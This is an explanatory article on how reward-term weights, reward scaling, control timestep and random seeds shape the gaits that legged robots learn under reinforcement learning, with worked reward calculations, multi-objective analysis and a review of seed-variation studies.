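# How reward weights, reward scale and timestep affect the gaits that legged robots learn

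## What is being tuned when a robot learns to walk?

Legged robots have two, four or more legs, usually with an electric motor at each joint. For decades engineers wrote the robots' controllers by hand, using models of the body and its contacts with the ground. Many laboratories now use reinforcement learning instead. A program controls a simulated robot, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts itself so that its actions bring more reward. The resulting function from sensor readings to actions is called a policy, and it is usually a neural network.

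The designer lists quantities to encourage or discourage, such as how closely the robot matches a commanded speed or how much torque it uses, and gives each a numerical weight. The designer rarely specifies how the legs should move. The gait, meaning the repeating pattern of footfalls, results from training. People tune the reward terms, their weights and their parameters (together, the reward configuration), but they usually care about the gait, which these settings affect only indirectly, through a long optimisation.

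Much of this work runs on a small family of codebases. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues released legged_gym, which simulates thousands of robots at once on a single graphics processor, with *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used it to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on stairs and rough ground in under twenty. According to the notice in Robotic Systems Lab's *legged gym*, the maintainers later moved its environments to the Orbit framework. Orbit grew into Isaac Lab, which runs on NVIDIA's simulator. *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) keeps Isaac Lab's way of assembling a task from separate terms but uses a different physics engine, MuJoCo Warp.

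### One control step

Each control step starts with an observation. In legged_gym, the observation contains the velocity of the robot's base, the direction of gravity, the joint positions and velocities, the previous action, and 108 measurements of the terrain around the body. The policy then outputs an action, which is one number per joint.

That number is a target for the joint's angle, and a simple spring-and-damper rule turns it into torque. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking*, a reimplementation of the Rudin task for the small four-legged Unitree A1, computes

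τ = 20 (0.25 a + q₀ − q) − 0.5 q̇,

where a is the action, q₀ the joint's default angle, q its present angle and q̇ its velocity. One unit of action therefore shifts the target by 0.25 radians.

The simulator then advances the physics by four steps of 0.005 seconds. Isaac Lab's *Hydra Configuration System* lists the same two values for its own walking task. The policy thus acts every 0.02 seconds, or 50 times a second, and this interval is the control timestep, dt. After the physics, the code checks whether the robot has fallen, evaluates every reward term, and adds them up:

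r = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the value of term i and wᵢ is its weight. By default, all of these codebases also multiply each term by dt, so a weight acts as a rate per second.

The training algorithm is nearly always Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 robots for 24 steps each, which gave 98,304 samples, then updated the policy, and repeated this cycle 1,500 times. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each state, which is the sum of future rewards discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. A reward 100 steps ahead, or two seconds of walking, still counts for 37% of its value. PPO compares what followed each action with the critic's prediction. It makes actions that did better than predicted more probable and the others less probable, and it removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% in one update.

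PPO receives the reward as a single number r, not as separate terms, so the weights affect the policy only through r. Two motions with the same discounted sum of r count as equally good in training, however different they look.

### The common reward terms

Most walking configurations draw on the same few formulas.

- Velocity tracking: exp(−‖v* − v‖² / σ), where v* is the commanded horizontal velocity, v the actual one, and σ is usually 0.25. It equals 1 for perfect tracking, 0.37 for an error of 0.5 m/s and 0.02 for an error of 1 m/s.
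- Squared torque: Σ τⱼ², summed over the joints j.
- Action rate: Σ (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)², the squared change between successive actions, which penalises jerky commands.
- Foot air time: Σ (t_air − 0.5), summed over the feet that touch down in this step, where t_air is how long the foot was off the ground in seconds.
- Termination: 1 on the step where the robot fails, and 0 otherwise. Running out of time does not count as failure.

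Penalties have negative weights, but the air-time term, whose weight is positive, also penalizes any swing shorter than half a second. *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, the guide for LeggedGym-Ex, a third-party derivative of legged_gym, sets the threshold at 0.3 seconds. With the same weight, a 0.4-second swing therefore loses reward in legged_gym but gains it in LeggedGym-Ex.

The tracking term is easy to misconfigure in a similar way. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* takes a parameter called std and squares it, so its usual setting of 0.5 matches a σ of 0.25. Someone who copies 0.25 into std gets a σ of 0.0625, a quarter of the intended value, and an error of 0.2 m/s then scores 0.53 instead of 0.85.

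### One step's reward, computed

The weights below come from MushroomRL's A1 environment. The term values are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a small robot in mid-stride. The command is 1.0 m/s straight ahead, but the robot moves at 0.8 m/s and turns at 0.2 rad/s. Each of its 12 joints applies 5 N·m of torque and accelerates at 100 rad/s², and the action for each joint changes by 0.5. No foot lands during the step.

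| Term | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity tracking | 0.852 | 1.0 | +0.852 |
| Turn-rate tracking | 0.852 | 0.5 | +0.426 |
| Vertical velocity, squared | 0.01 | −2.0 | −0.020 |
| Roll and pitch rates, squared | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| Torque, squared | 300 | −0.0002 | −0.060 |
| Joint acceleration, squared | 120,000 | −0.00000025 | −0.030 |
| Action rate | 3 | −0.01 | −0.030 |
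| Foot air time | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Leg collisions | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Joint-limit overrun | 0 | −10.0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | +1.113 |

Multiplied by the control timestep, the reward for this step is about 0.022.

The weights on joint acceleration and action rate differ by a factor of 40,000, but the two terms contribute the same amount. The joint-limit term has the largest weight in the table, −10, but contributes nothing. Each weight has the inverse units of the term it applies to, so its size means little until it is multiplied by the term's typical value on that robot.

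If two feet now land after 0.3 seconds in the air, the air-time term becomes 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4, and the sum for that timestep falls from 1.113 to 0.713. This is by far the largest penalty in that timestep, but it occurs only at touchdown. Averaged over a 0.6-second stride with four landings, it comes to −0.027 per timestep, about the same as the action-rate term.

LeggedGym-Ex suggests weights from −0.0001 to −0.01 for energy penalties such as squared torque, but −0.01 would be too strong here. It would make the torque penalty in the table −3.0, twice the size of the 1.5 that both tracking terms can reach together. MushroomRL's code sets any negative total reward to zero, and LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* does the same by default. Every motion with torques this large would then score zero, so PPO could not use the reward to tell them apart.

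Published reward weights can only be compared alongside their formulas. For the action-rate penalty, Rudin and colleagues list a weight of 0.25 on the squared speed of the target joint angles, in radians per second, while MushroomRL uses 0.01 on the squared change in the raw action. Taken literally, and with MushroomRL's action scaling, Rudin and colleagues' penalty is about 3,900 times heavier. The difference is probably due to loose notation in their paper, but readers can't confirm that from the paper alone.

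A real training log shows the same thing for termination. Arm's *Train a Humanoid Locomotion Policy with Isaac Lab on DGX Spark* lists each term's contribution for the Unitree H1, a humanoid, at iteration 15 of 3,000, when every episode still ended in a fall, after 61 steps on average. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces the weights, which are −200 for termination and 1.0 for velocity tracking. With a timestep of 0.02 seconds, one fall subtracts 200 × 0.02 = 4 units of reward. Those 4 units account for three quarters of the mean episode reward of −5.35, and dividing them by the 20-second maximum episode length gives the −0.2 in the log. Tracking the commanded velocity perfectly for a full episode would add 20 units, so a fall cancels only four seconds of perfect tracking, despite the much larger weight. Once the robot stops falling, the termination term contributes nothing.

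### How to tell gaits apart

The standard picture of a gait is the footfall diagram: one horizontal line per leg, with a bar wherever that foot is on the ground. Two measurements summarise it. The duty factor is the fraction of the stride a foot spends on the ground. The phase offset is the delay between a leg's touchdown and that of a reference leg, as a fraction of the stride. With the left front leg as reference, the ideal forms of four common gaits are:

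| Gait | Right front | Left hind | Right hind | Typical duty factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | above 0.5 |
| Trot | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | near 0.5, lower when running |
| Bound | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| Pronk | 0 | 0 | 0 | below 0.5 |

In a walk, the feet land one at a time. In a trot, diagonal pairs land together. In a bound, the front pair lands and then the hind pair, and in a pronk all four feet land at once. For two-legged robots, an offset of 0.5 means walking, or running if the duty factor is below 0.5, and an offset of 0 means hopping.

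In real gaits, the offsets between footfalls vary continuously. A bound turns into a pronk as the gap between front and hind landings shrinks, so any count of "bounds" depends on the chosen tolerance. The duty factor also depends on a threshold. MushroomRL registers a foot as touching the ground when the vertical force exceeds 1 newton, and the force on a lightly dragging foot can be above or below that.

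Researchers often add the cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance:

CoT = E / (m g d) = P / (m g v),

with E the energy, P the average power, m the mass, g the gravitational acceleration, d the distance and v the speed. It has no units. A 12 kg robot that draws 120 watts at 1 m/s has a cost of transport of about 1.0. The figure depends on which power goes in. The power term in mjlab's *Rewards* counts only the positive mechanical power of the motors, while an example in LeggedGym-Ex adds up absolute values, which charges the robot for braking too. Squared torque is not energy either: a robot standing on bent knees has plenty of torque and no mechanical power. And the cost of transport does not identify a gait, since a trot and a bound can have the same one.

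### Return, gait and failure to walk

Changing the reward weights can alter the return or the gait, or stop the robot from walking, and papers often treat evidence of one of these effects as evidence of another.

The return is the easiest to measure but also the easiest to misread, because it depends on the weights as well as on how the robot moves. Doubling the torque weight in the table above lowers the sum by 0.06, even though every joint moves exactly as before. According to Arm's guide, a higher mean reward means better walking. That holds at best within one run with fixed weights and terrain, but the H1 task in the guide moves robots to harder terrain as they improve. Rudin and colleagues switched off their own terrain progression before using total reward to compare policies, because a better policy would otherwise meet harder ground and score lower.

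Evidence about a gait needs to include footfall data. Rudin and colleagues put no gait-specific term in their reward and report that the policy always converged to a trot, often with a dragging leg or a body carried too high or too low. They then tuned the weights until these faults went away. Their tuning therefore changed how well the robot trotted, and the label "trot" covered both the bad policies and the good one. Duty factors for each leg would have distinguished them, because a dragging foot hardly leaves the ground. Zakka and colleagues report that a humanoid learned a natural running gait from mjlab's velocity-tracking reward, and they link to videos of it. This is reasonable evidence that the robot runs, but much weaker evidence about how its gait would respond to a different weight or random seed.

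Failure to walk is a third matter, and it can mean either falling over or using another gait, such as hopping. Rudin and colleagues found that Cassie, a two-legged robot, needed an additional reward term for standing on one foot before it would walk. This finding is consistent with Cassie either hopping or falling over without that term.

Standing still is the failure that is hardest to detect from returns. Under MushroomRL's weights, a robot that stands still when commanded to move straight ahead at 0.25 m/s receives 0.78 for linear tracking and 0.5 for turn-rate tracking, which leaves 1.22 after the table's torque penalty. A robot that tracks the command perfectly but incurs all the penalties in the table, plus the average penalty for its short steps, receives 1.31.

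## Why can a small change of weight change the gait?

In the slow-command example above, standing still earns only 7% less total reward than walking. PPO compares motions only by their total reward, so when two gaits have nearly the same total, a slight change in one weight can change which gait scores higher.

### Where the best gait switches

For a given policy, let Jᵢ be the expected discounted sum of reward term i before weighting. These sums form a vector J, which depends on how the robot moves but not on the weights. The return is

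w·J = Σᵢ wᵢ Jᵢ

and the best policy is the one with the largest w·J.

Here is an invented example with two terms, velocity tracking (weight 1) and power. The command is 1 m/s, and w is the energy weight per watt, written as a positive number and subtracted. Each second, the robot earns

- 0.96 − 140w if it trots,
- 0.90 − 100w if it walks,
- 0.018 if it stands still, since exp(−1/0.25) = 0.018 and motionless joints use no mechanical power.

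With a control timestep of 0.02 seconds and a discount factor of 0.99, multiplying each of these figures by two seconds gives the corresponding discounted return, so the ranking is the same.

| Energy weight w | Trot | Walk | Stand | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.890 | 0.850 | 0.018 | Trot |
| 0.00145 | 0.757 | 0.755 | 0.018 | Trot |
| 0.00155 | 0.743 | 0.745 | 0.018 | Walk |
| 0.005 | 0.260 | 0.400 | 0.018 | Walk |
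| 0.01 | −0.440 | −0.100 | 0.018 | Stand |

The trot and the walk have equal returns at w = 0.06/40 = 0.0015. Raising the weight from 0.00145 to 0.00155 changes the best gait, although the two gaits' returns differ by only about 0.3% at either weight. The best return falls slightly, from 0.757 to 0.745, while the power used by the best gait drops from 140 to 100 watts. A plot of the best return against weight would therefore bend only faintly at 0.0015, while a plot of power or footfalls would show a step. Above about 0.0088, standing still is best.

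The same holds for any finite set of policies and any number of terms. As *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains, each policy's weighted value is a linear function of the weights, so the highest value, plotted against the weights, forms a piecewise linear, convex surface. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves both properties for the optimal value and notes that convexity makes it continuous. The best return therefore changes continuously with the weights, but the best policy switches wherever two flat pieces of the surface meet.

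Some gaits are not the best at any weight. Suppose the robot also had an amble that earned 0.92 for tracking and used 125 watts. It would track better than the walk and use less power than the trot. But at w = 0.0015 it would earn 0.733, while the walk and the trot would each earn 0.750, and at every other weight at least one of them would beat it. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) uses the term "convex hull" for the set of policies that are best for at least one weighting. If training finds the optimum, adjusting these weights can't produce a gait outside that set.

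### How many gaits can do the same job?

The example assumes that quite different gaits can satisfy one command about equally well. Margolis and Agrawal (2022) showed this in *Walk These Ways* on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. They trained a single policy on flat ground to follow velocity commands, with eight further inputs that set the timing between the feet, stepping frequency, body height and other features of the motion. Extra reward terms encouraged the robot to match the style these inputs specified. An operator could then switch the robot between trotting, pronking, bounding and pacing, in which the two legs on each side land together. For comparison, they also trained a "gait-free" policy without the style terms.

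The simulated results below give tracking as a fraction of the maximum reward in the flat training environment, and positive mechanical power at 1 m/s.

| Gait | Velocity tracking | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0.95 | 24 W |
| Pronk | 0.94 | 43 W |
| Pace | 0.91 | 25 W |
| Bound | 0.88 | 39 W |
| Gait-free | 0.96 | 35 W |

All five survived every flat-ground episode. Tracking barely separates the trot from the pronk, so which scores higher depends on the other reward terms. But the trot beats the pace, pronk and bound on both tracking and power, so no weight on power could make any of those three the best. Changing a weight can change which of two gaits scores higher only if each has an advantage in some term. This is true of the trot and the gait-free policy, since one tracks better by 0.01 and the other uses 11 watts less. They would tie at a power weight near w = 0.0009. That estimate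 is very rough, because rounding in the tracking figures could put the tie anywhere from 0 to 0.0018, and the tracking figures cover many speeds while the power figures cover one.

How often real robots are near a boundary between gaits depends on how much the gaits differ in energy use. *Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators* (Zhang, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work for the claim that energy differences between robot gaits are inconsequential. Margolis and Agrawal's results for trotting and pacing fit that claim, but in their results pronking uses 79% more power than trotting. Their policy was rewarded for performing each gait on request, so the robot can perform these gaits, but an ordinary reward might not produce them.

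### When the gait should not jump

By this argument, a small change of weight should not switch the gait when the weights are far from a boundary. In the invented example, the trot's lead over the walk is 0.06 − 40w. At w = 0.0005 the lead is 0.04, and the weight would have to triple to erase it. In general, a change δ in the weights reverses the order of policies a and b only if δ·(J_b − J_a) exceeds a's current lead. If two gaits score the same on a term, changing that term's weight cannot reverse their order.

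The gait also changes without a jump if one gait can deform gradually into the other and the gaits in between score well. Suppose a setting s moves the robot from the same walk as before, at s = 0, to the same trot, at s = 1, with power 100 + 40s and tracking 0.96 − 0.06(1 − s)². The best setting is then s = 1 − 333w. When the weight w rises from 0.00145 to 0.00155, s falls from 0.517 to 0.483 and power falls from 120.7 to 119.3 watts, a change of 1.3 watts instead of 40.

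Whether the gait changes gradually or jumps depends on how well the intermediate gaits score. Here the halfway gait tracks at 0.945, better than the 0.93 average of the two ends. If it tracked worse than that average, perhaps because uneven footfalls rocked the body, it would be like the amble above and the jump would return. So the gait can still jump even when phase offsets can vary continuously. Margolis and Agrawal's policy accepts intermediate timings, such as a gallop between the pronk and the trot, but they chose the four symmetric patterns for training partly because these are known to be more stable. This hints that some intermediate gaits score worse, though they did not measure it for this purpose.

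Research on simulated robot control gives conflicting answers about whether the policies with the best trade-offs between objectives typically form one continuous family. In *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020) report that these policies form several disjoint families, which one continuous family cannot represent well. In *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) found on seven control problems that a single curved line or surface in the space of network parameters approximates the set of these policies well. But they generated the parameters of all the policies with one network, which builds in some continuity. Policies with similar parameters may also have different footfalls, so the gait could change abruptly even along a smooth curve.

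*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a single policy that receives the weights as an input, with an added training term that keeps differences in behaviour proportional to differences in weights. If the policy's behaviour changed smoothly with the weights, this would be partly due to the training method, so it would not show how separately trained policies respond.

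### Do the formal results apply to walking?

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) examines how the optimal policy depends on the reward. The paper is about language models, but its central theorems cover a broader class of problems. They concern the optimal value of an action, which is the return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards.

If the reward changes by at most ε at every step, the optimal action values change by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, that is 100ε. If every state has exactly one best action under this reward and all nearby ones, the best action changes continuously with the reward. If a finite number of actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch which one is chosen. Xu proves this by slightly raising the value of one tied action and working backwards to the reward that would produce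 the new values.

Locomotion meets some of the theorems' assumptions, since joint angles and usable torques are bounded and γ is below one. Contact is harder to reconcile with them. The theorems require outcomes to vary continuously with state and action, but a foot one millimetre lower may catch on a step instead of clearing it. Soft contact models replace this jump with a steep but continuous change. The theorems also require a continuous reward, but collision penalties, termination and foot air time all change abruptly when a contact force crosses a threshold. Xu points out that any reward is continuous when the states form a finite set, as they do for text, but joint angles do not form a finite set.

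The uniqueness condition fails for a left-right symmetric robot that starts from a symmetric stance. The robot can step off with either foot for the same return, so it has two best actions at every weighting. Changing the weight on torque does not break this tie, because both first steps use the same torque. Xu's proof of discontinuity allows any small change to the reward, including one that favours the left foot in one state, but a weight change is much more restricted. The theorem therefore shows that the best policy can change abruptly at some reward functions, but not that a given weight sweep will cross one of them. Comparing J vectors is more direct and does not require continuous contact or rewards.

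Xu also proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions random, makes the optimal policy change continuously with the reward. If the reward per step changes by ε, the probability that shifts from some actions to others is at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)), where α is the size of the bonus. Margolis and Agrawal list α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which would make the limit 5,000ε. In the invented example, raising the energy weight by 0.0001 changes a trotting robot's reward by 0.0001 × 140 × 0.02 = 0.00028 per step. The limit is then 1.4, which does not restrict how much the policy can change, because no probability can exceed 1. The result also assumes that the bonus counts towards future return, whereas PPO implementations usually apply it only to the current action. A policy that changes continuously in this sense can still switch gait over a very narrow range of weights.

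The theorems describe the true optimum, and Xu notes that they leave out the noise of training with algorithms such as PPO. In the paper's test, slightly modifying one of three reward models changed a language model's benchmark scores considerably. Xu compared one trained model with another, so ordinary variation between runs could explain some of that change.

### Training can settle on a different gait

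A weight can also change the gait a robot learns without changing which gait would get the most reward. PPO improves a policy in small steps from what the robot has already tried, so it can stop at a local optimum, a motion that no small adjustment improves even though a very different motion would get more reward.

Suppose the robot in the invented example first moves forward in a clumsy shuffle, at 0.2 m/s and 200 watts. The shuffle earns 0.077 − 200w per second, and standing earns 0.018. The shuffle therefore earns slightly more than standing at w = 0.00028 (0.021) but less at w = 0.00031 (0.015). A trot would be by far the best gait at either weight, earning about 0.92. But at the higher weight, the robot's early attempts make forward movement less probable, and it may end up standing still unless random exploration carries it past this point. Even potential-based shaping, a form of added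 reward that provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged, can affect the gait through its effect on early training.

Margolis and Agrawal observed that some gaits are easier to learn than others. Trotting and pronking dominated early in training, while pacing and bounding performed well once they emerged. The policy was rewarded for all four gaits, so this result doesn't show that an ordinary run would get stuck in a trot. The trot that Rudin and colleagues obtained in every run could have been the best gait under their reward weights or just the easiest to learn.

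Zhang and colleagues retrained policies for the four-legged MIT Mini Cheetah with identical settings. In several configurations, the robots often used only two or three legs, and the raised leg differed between runs. Lifting the left or right front foot gives mirror-image gaits with equal returns, which is enough to explain why the raised leg differed. It is less clear why leaving a leg unused would be the best way to walk. A local optimum is a plausible explanation, but confirming it would require finding a four-legged gait with a higher return under the same reward.

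### An experiment to separate the two causes

Suppose training consistently gives a trot at weight A and a walk at a slightly higher weight B across several seeds. To find out why, an experimenter could run both policies with the same commands, terrain and starting states, record each policy's J, and compute its return under both weights. If the best gait has changed, the trot will have the higher return at A and the walk will have the higher return at B. If one gait has the higher return at both weights, the change of weight has only affected which gait training reached.

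Each policy has an advantage at the weight it was trained at, so the experimenter should first continue training both policies at both weights and check that they keep their footfalls. The experimenter must then compare their returns, because a trot can persist at weight B as a local optimum even when another gait earns a higher return. Starting further runs from a pace, a bound and a pronk would test whether a third gait is better than both original gaits. Margolis and Agrawal's policy could supply those starting gaits, with the style terms removed before training continues.

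If returns varied by 5% between episodes, estimating each policy's mean return with a standard error of 0.1%, precise enough to resolve the 0.3% gap in the invented example, would take about 2,500 episodes per policy. A simulator that runs thousands of robots at once can complete these quickly, but more episodes don't remove differences in how well each training run went, so several seeds are also necessary.

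The starting state can also affect the gait. Zhang and colleagues gave one policy an internal timing signal for each leg and ran it 500 times from random timings. It settled into different gaits, mostly trots and pronks according to the paper's text, but trots and bounds according to a figure caption. Researchers who run each policy only once could therefore mistake an effect of the starting state for an effect of the weight.

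For some rewards, the experimenter also can't reweight J afterwards from the term totals alone. MushroomRL sets negative total rewards to zero, and Margolis and Agrawal multiply the task reward by an exponential of the penalties, so the return is no longer a weighted sum of term totals. The best gait can still switch as the weights change, but to reweight J the experimenter must log every term at every step and recompute the reward from those values.

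## How much does the gait vary when only the random seed changes?

Two training runs with the same reward weights can end in different gaits because different seeds produce different random events during training. If a quarter of runs end in a bound whatever the weight, a single bound at a new weight is not evidence that the weight affected the gait. Any effect of a weight has to be judged against the variation between seeds.

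### What the seed controls

One number usually sets everything random in a run. According to Isaac Lab's *Reproducibility and Determinism*, the code seeds the CPU and GPU generators across several libraries at once, and the training scripts pass the same seed to the simulated environment. In a typical locomotion task these generators determine:

- the initial parameters of the policy and critic networks,
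- the exploration noise added to each action,
- how PPO shuffles its samples into batches,
- the terrain, the starting poses and the commanded velocities,
- the randomised physics, such as friction, body mass and pushes.

A new seed changes several sources of randomness at once, so comparing seeds measures only their combined effect. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) isolated individual sources.

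The initial network is a plausible main source of gait variation between seeds in legged robots, because all 4,096 robots in a run share it, while differences in terrain, commands and pushes partly average out across them. An experimenter could test this by training many runs from the same initial parameters while varying everything else, and then varying only the initial parameters.

Using the same seed at two different reward weights does not remove the variation due to the seed. Both runs start from the same network, but their rewards differ, so their first updates differ too. After that, the same random numbers act on different policies, and the runs drift apart as if their seeds differed.

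### Why a fixed seed may not repeat a run

According to Isaac Lab's documentation, simulations of rigid bodies and jointed robots give identical results on the same hardware and software version. Other hardware may round numbers differently. Even on one machine, the GPU can perform operations in a different order, which can change the result. For example, in single-precision arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the format cannot store 100,000,001, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

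According to the Isaac Lab documentation, changing physical parameters during a simulation can alter this order. One example is randomising surface materials, which is why users are advised to do it only at setup. The initial differences are tiny, but they can grow quickly when a robot walks. A difference in the last digit of a value can change whether a foot touches down in one physics step or the next, and PPO then receives different data.

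mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* warns that MuJoCo Warp, the engine mjlab runs on, does not yet guarantee determinism, so training runs are not perfectly reproducible even with a fixed seed. One cause is that parallel GPU threads number contacts from a shared counter, so the same contacts can appear in a different order each time. In *Add opt.deterministic flag with post-narrowphase contact sort*, the contributor mar-yan24 proposed an optional setting that sorts the contacts afterwards, as the first of several changes.

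Restarting from a saved state can cause the same problem. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* explains that PhysX, Isaac Lab's engine, keeps internal contact information that a saved state omits, so a replay that starts with bodies in contact may differ from the original. This can apply to almost any saved state of a walking robot, because the robot nearly always has a foot on the ground.

A seed doesn't fully identify a run, and Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) also distinguish between the two in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. If training were fully deterministic, someone could repeat a particular trot exactly by reusing its seed, but a robot trained with a different seed would be no more likely to trot.

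### How much returns vary between seeds

Most of the evidence on seeds concerns returns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, to train HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane. They trained it ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average learning curves differed enough to look as if they came from different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

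Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this result shows that a badly misleading split exists, but not how common such splits are. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) had already reported the same effect for TRPO and another algorithm, DDPG. The size of the problem also depends on the robot. In Henderson and colleagues' PPO results, the 95% confidence bounds lie about 37% above and below the mean return for HalfCheetah, but only 5% for Hopper, a one-legged robot.

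To find out how many runs a reliable comparison needs, Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and repeatedly drew smaller samples from the results. Papers typically used three to ten runs, but the median score across games needed roughly 50 to 100 before its uncertainty became acceptably small. That number does not transfer to gaits because it applies to a median over video games, but their main recommendation, to report an interval instead of a single average, still applies.

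An average can be misleading about individual runs even when it is reported with an interval. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and a second algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. About two thirds of the return distributions differed significantly from a bell curve, and some had two separate peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO runs failed, so a researcher who trained three runs would have a 34% chance of seeing no failures.

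More runs narrow the confidence interval for the mean but don't make the next run more predictable, so Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the range between the 5th and 95th percentile runs. When they used PPO to train a two-legged figure to stand up, returns ranged from about 200 to 900 out of a possible 1,000. They trained for 10 million steps without parallel environments, whereas Rudin and colleagues used about 147 million samples from thousands of robots. Variation could be quite different in massively parallel training.

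### Equal returns, different motion

Seeds with similar returns can produce different gaits. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) compared two Hopper policies trained with SAC that had about the same return. One moved with a curved posture and was sometimes faster but prone to falling, while the other hopped upright and was very stable. This is direct evidence that policies with similar returns can move in visibly different ways, although the comparison did not include footfall measurements.

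They also tested how much one more training update could change a policy. They trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with three algorithms and 20 seeds per algorithm, and took policies from ten points in each run, 600 in total. They then updated each policy in 1,000 alternative ways, each using a different batch of data, and measured the return after each update. For some policies, up to about 10% of these updates left the return below half its most common value.

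In the cases examined closely, the update had not produced a new gait. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, a planar two-legged robot, the failing policy earned reward at almost the same rate as a successful one until it suddenly misstepped and then fell or got stuck. This is evidence that a single update can make a gait fragile, but only weak evidence that it can turn a trot into a bound. The last saved policy of a run may therefore be unrepresentative, and testing several late checkpoints would be safer.

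Rahn and colleagues then averaged the parameters of pairs of policies in varying proportions. The return usually stayed high across these mixtures when both policies came from the same run, but it often collapsed when they came from different runs. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them could fail even if both robots trot identically. The collapse therefore doesn't establish that different seeds find different gaits.

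Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, continued this work with ten seeds on four simulated robots. After single PPO updates, the standard deviation of the return was 799 for Walker2D and 106 for Ant. Penalising extreme values in the critic's predicted returns cut the standard deviation for Walker2D to 196. They motivate the method partly by unstable gaits, but they measured returns, so the result doesn't establish that the gait became more consistent.

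### What locomotion papers report

Few locomotion papers seem to report gait counts by seed. Ordonez-Apraez, Agudo and colleagues (2021) provide the most direct comparison in *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples*. They used SAC to train two simulated robots, the 2.2 kg four-legged Solo and the 1.3 kg two-legged Bolt, and report results across five seeds. The reward favoured low torque and low power. An episode ended if the robot's speed differed too much from the target or if it drifted too far sideways from its path.

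Under these conditions every seed learned to move at the required speed, but none learned a natural gait. The robots took short, rapid steps on nearly straight legs, with no regular rhythm. In a second version, the episode also ended if the robot's centre of mass strayed too far from the path of a mass bouncing on a spring. Solo then trotted in every experiment, at both speeds tested, and Bolt always ran. Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues report that limb coordination varied much less across seeds.

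Both versions used the same reward formula, and the unconstrained robots did as well or slightly better on learning speed, robustness and cost of transport, so reward curves alone would not have shown the difference. But the evidence for consistency across seeds is limited to descriptions and videos, without phase offsets or duty factors for each run. In the spring model, Solo also has two feet on the ground during each stance, which may partly explain why different seeds produced a trot.

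Other work suggests that training runs with different seeds can learn the same gait in different orientations. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) rewarded a four-legged robot for reaching a position instead of tracking a velocity. The robot learned an asymmetric gait with three phases and moved diagonally. Each training run settled on a fixed walking direction, which varied randomly between runs. The measured variation between seeds will therefore be higher if mirror images are counted as separate gaits.

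The same 2022 paper suggests that trots are so common elsewhere because they let the body move at nearly constant velocity, which a velocity-tracking reward favours. If that is right, the type of gait could vary little between seeds under the most common rewards, at least far from a boundary between gaits. Near a boundary, where two gaits earn almost the same return, chance events early in training are more likely to determine which one the robot learns. A baseline for seed variation measured at one reward weight may therefore not hold at another.

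Recent papers do little to test how much the gait varies between seeds. *Bridge the Gap* (2025) trained a four-legged robot in five gait styles under three conditions, which gave 15 policies, apparently one for each combination. One style left the gait free by omitting symmetry terms, but one policy per condition cannot show how often the resulting gait would recur. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) imposes 11 gaits through coupled oscillators that fix the timing between the legs. The seed could still affect how well the robot performs each gait, but it can do little to change which gait the robot uses. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) compared PPO with a modified SAC on seven different legged robots, using the same rewards for both, but its main claim is about performance rather than gait.

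Measuring the gait for each seed would not be hard. Zhang and colleagues, for example, measure the touchdown delays of three legs relative to the fourth, average each delay over two strides, and assign the result to the nearest of four ideal gaits. If the nearest is too far away, they label the motion a transition.

When different seeds produce different gaits, the gait labels need to be counted, not averaged. Suppose seven of ten runs produce a trot and three produce a pace. With the left front leg as reference, the left hind leg has a phase offset of 0.5 in a trot and 0 in a pace. The average offset is 0.35, which matches neither gait.

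### How many seeds are enough?

If 80% of seeds produce a trot, three seeds will all produce one with probability 0.8³ = 0.51. A paper could therefore easily report three trots out of three even when one seed in five produces something else.

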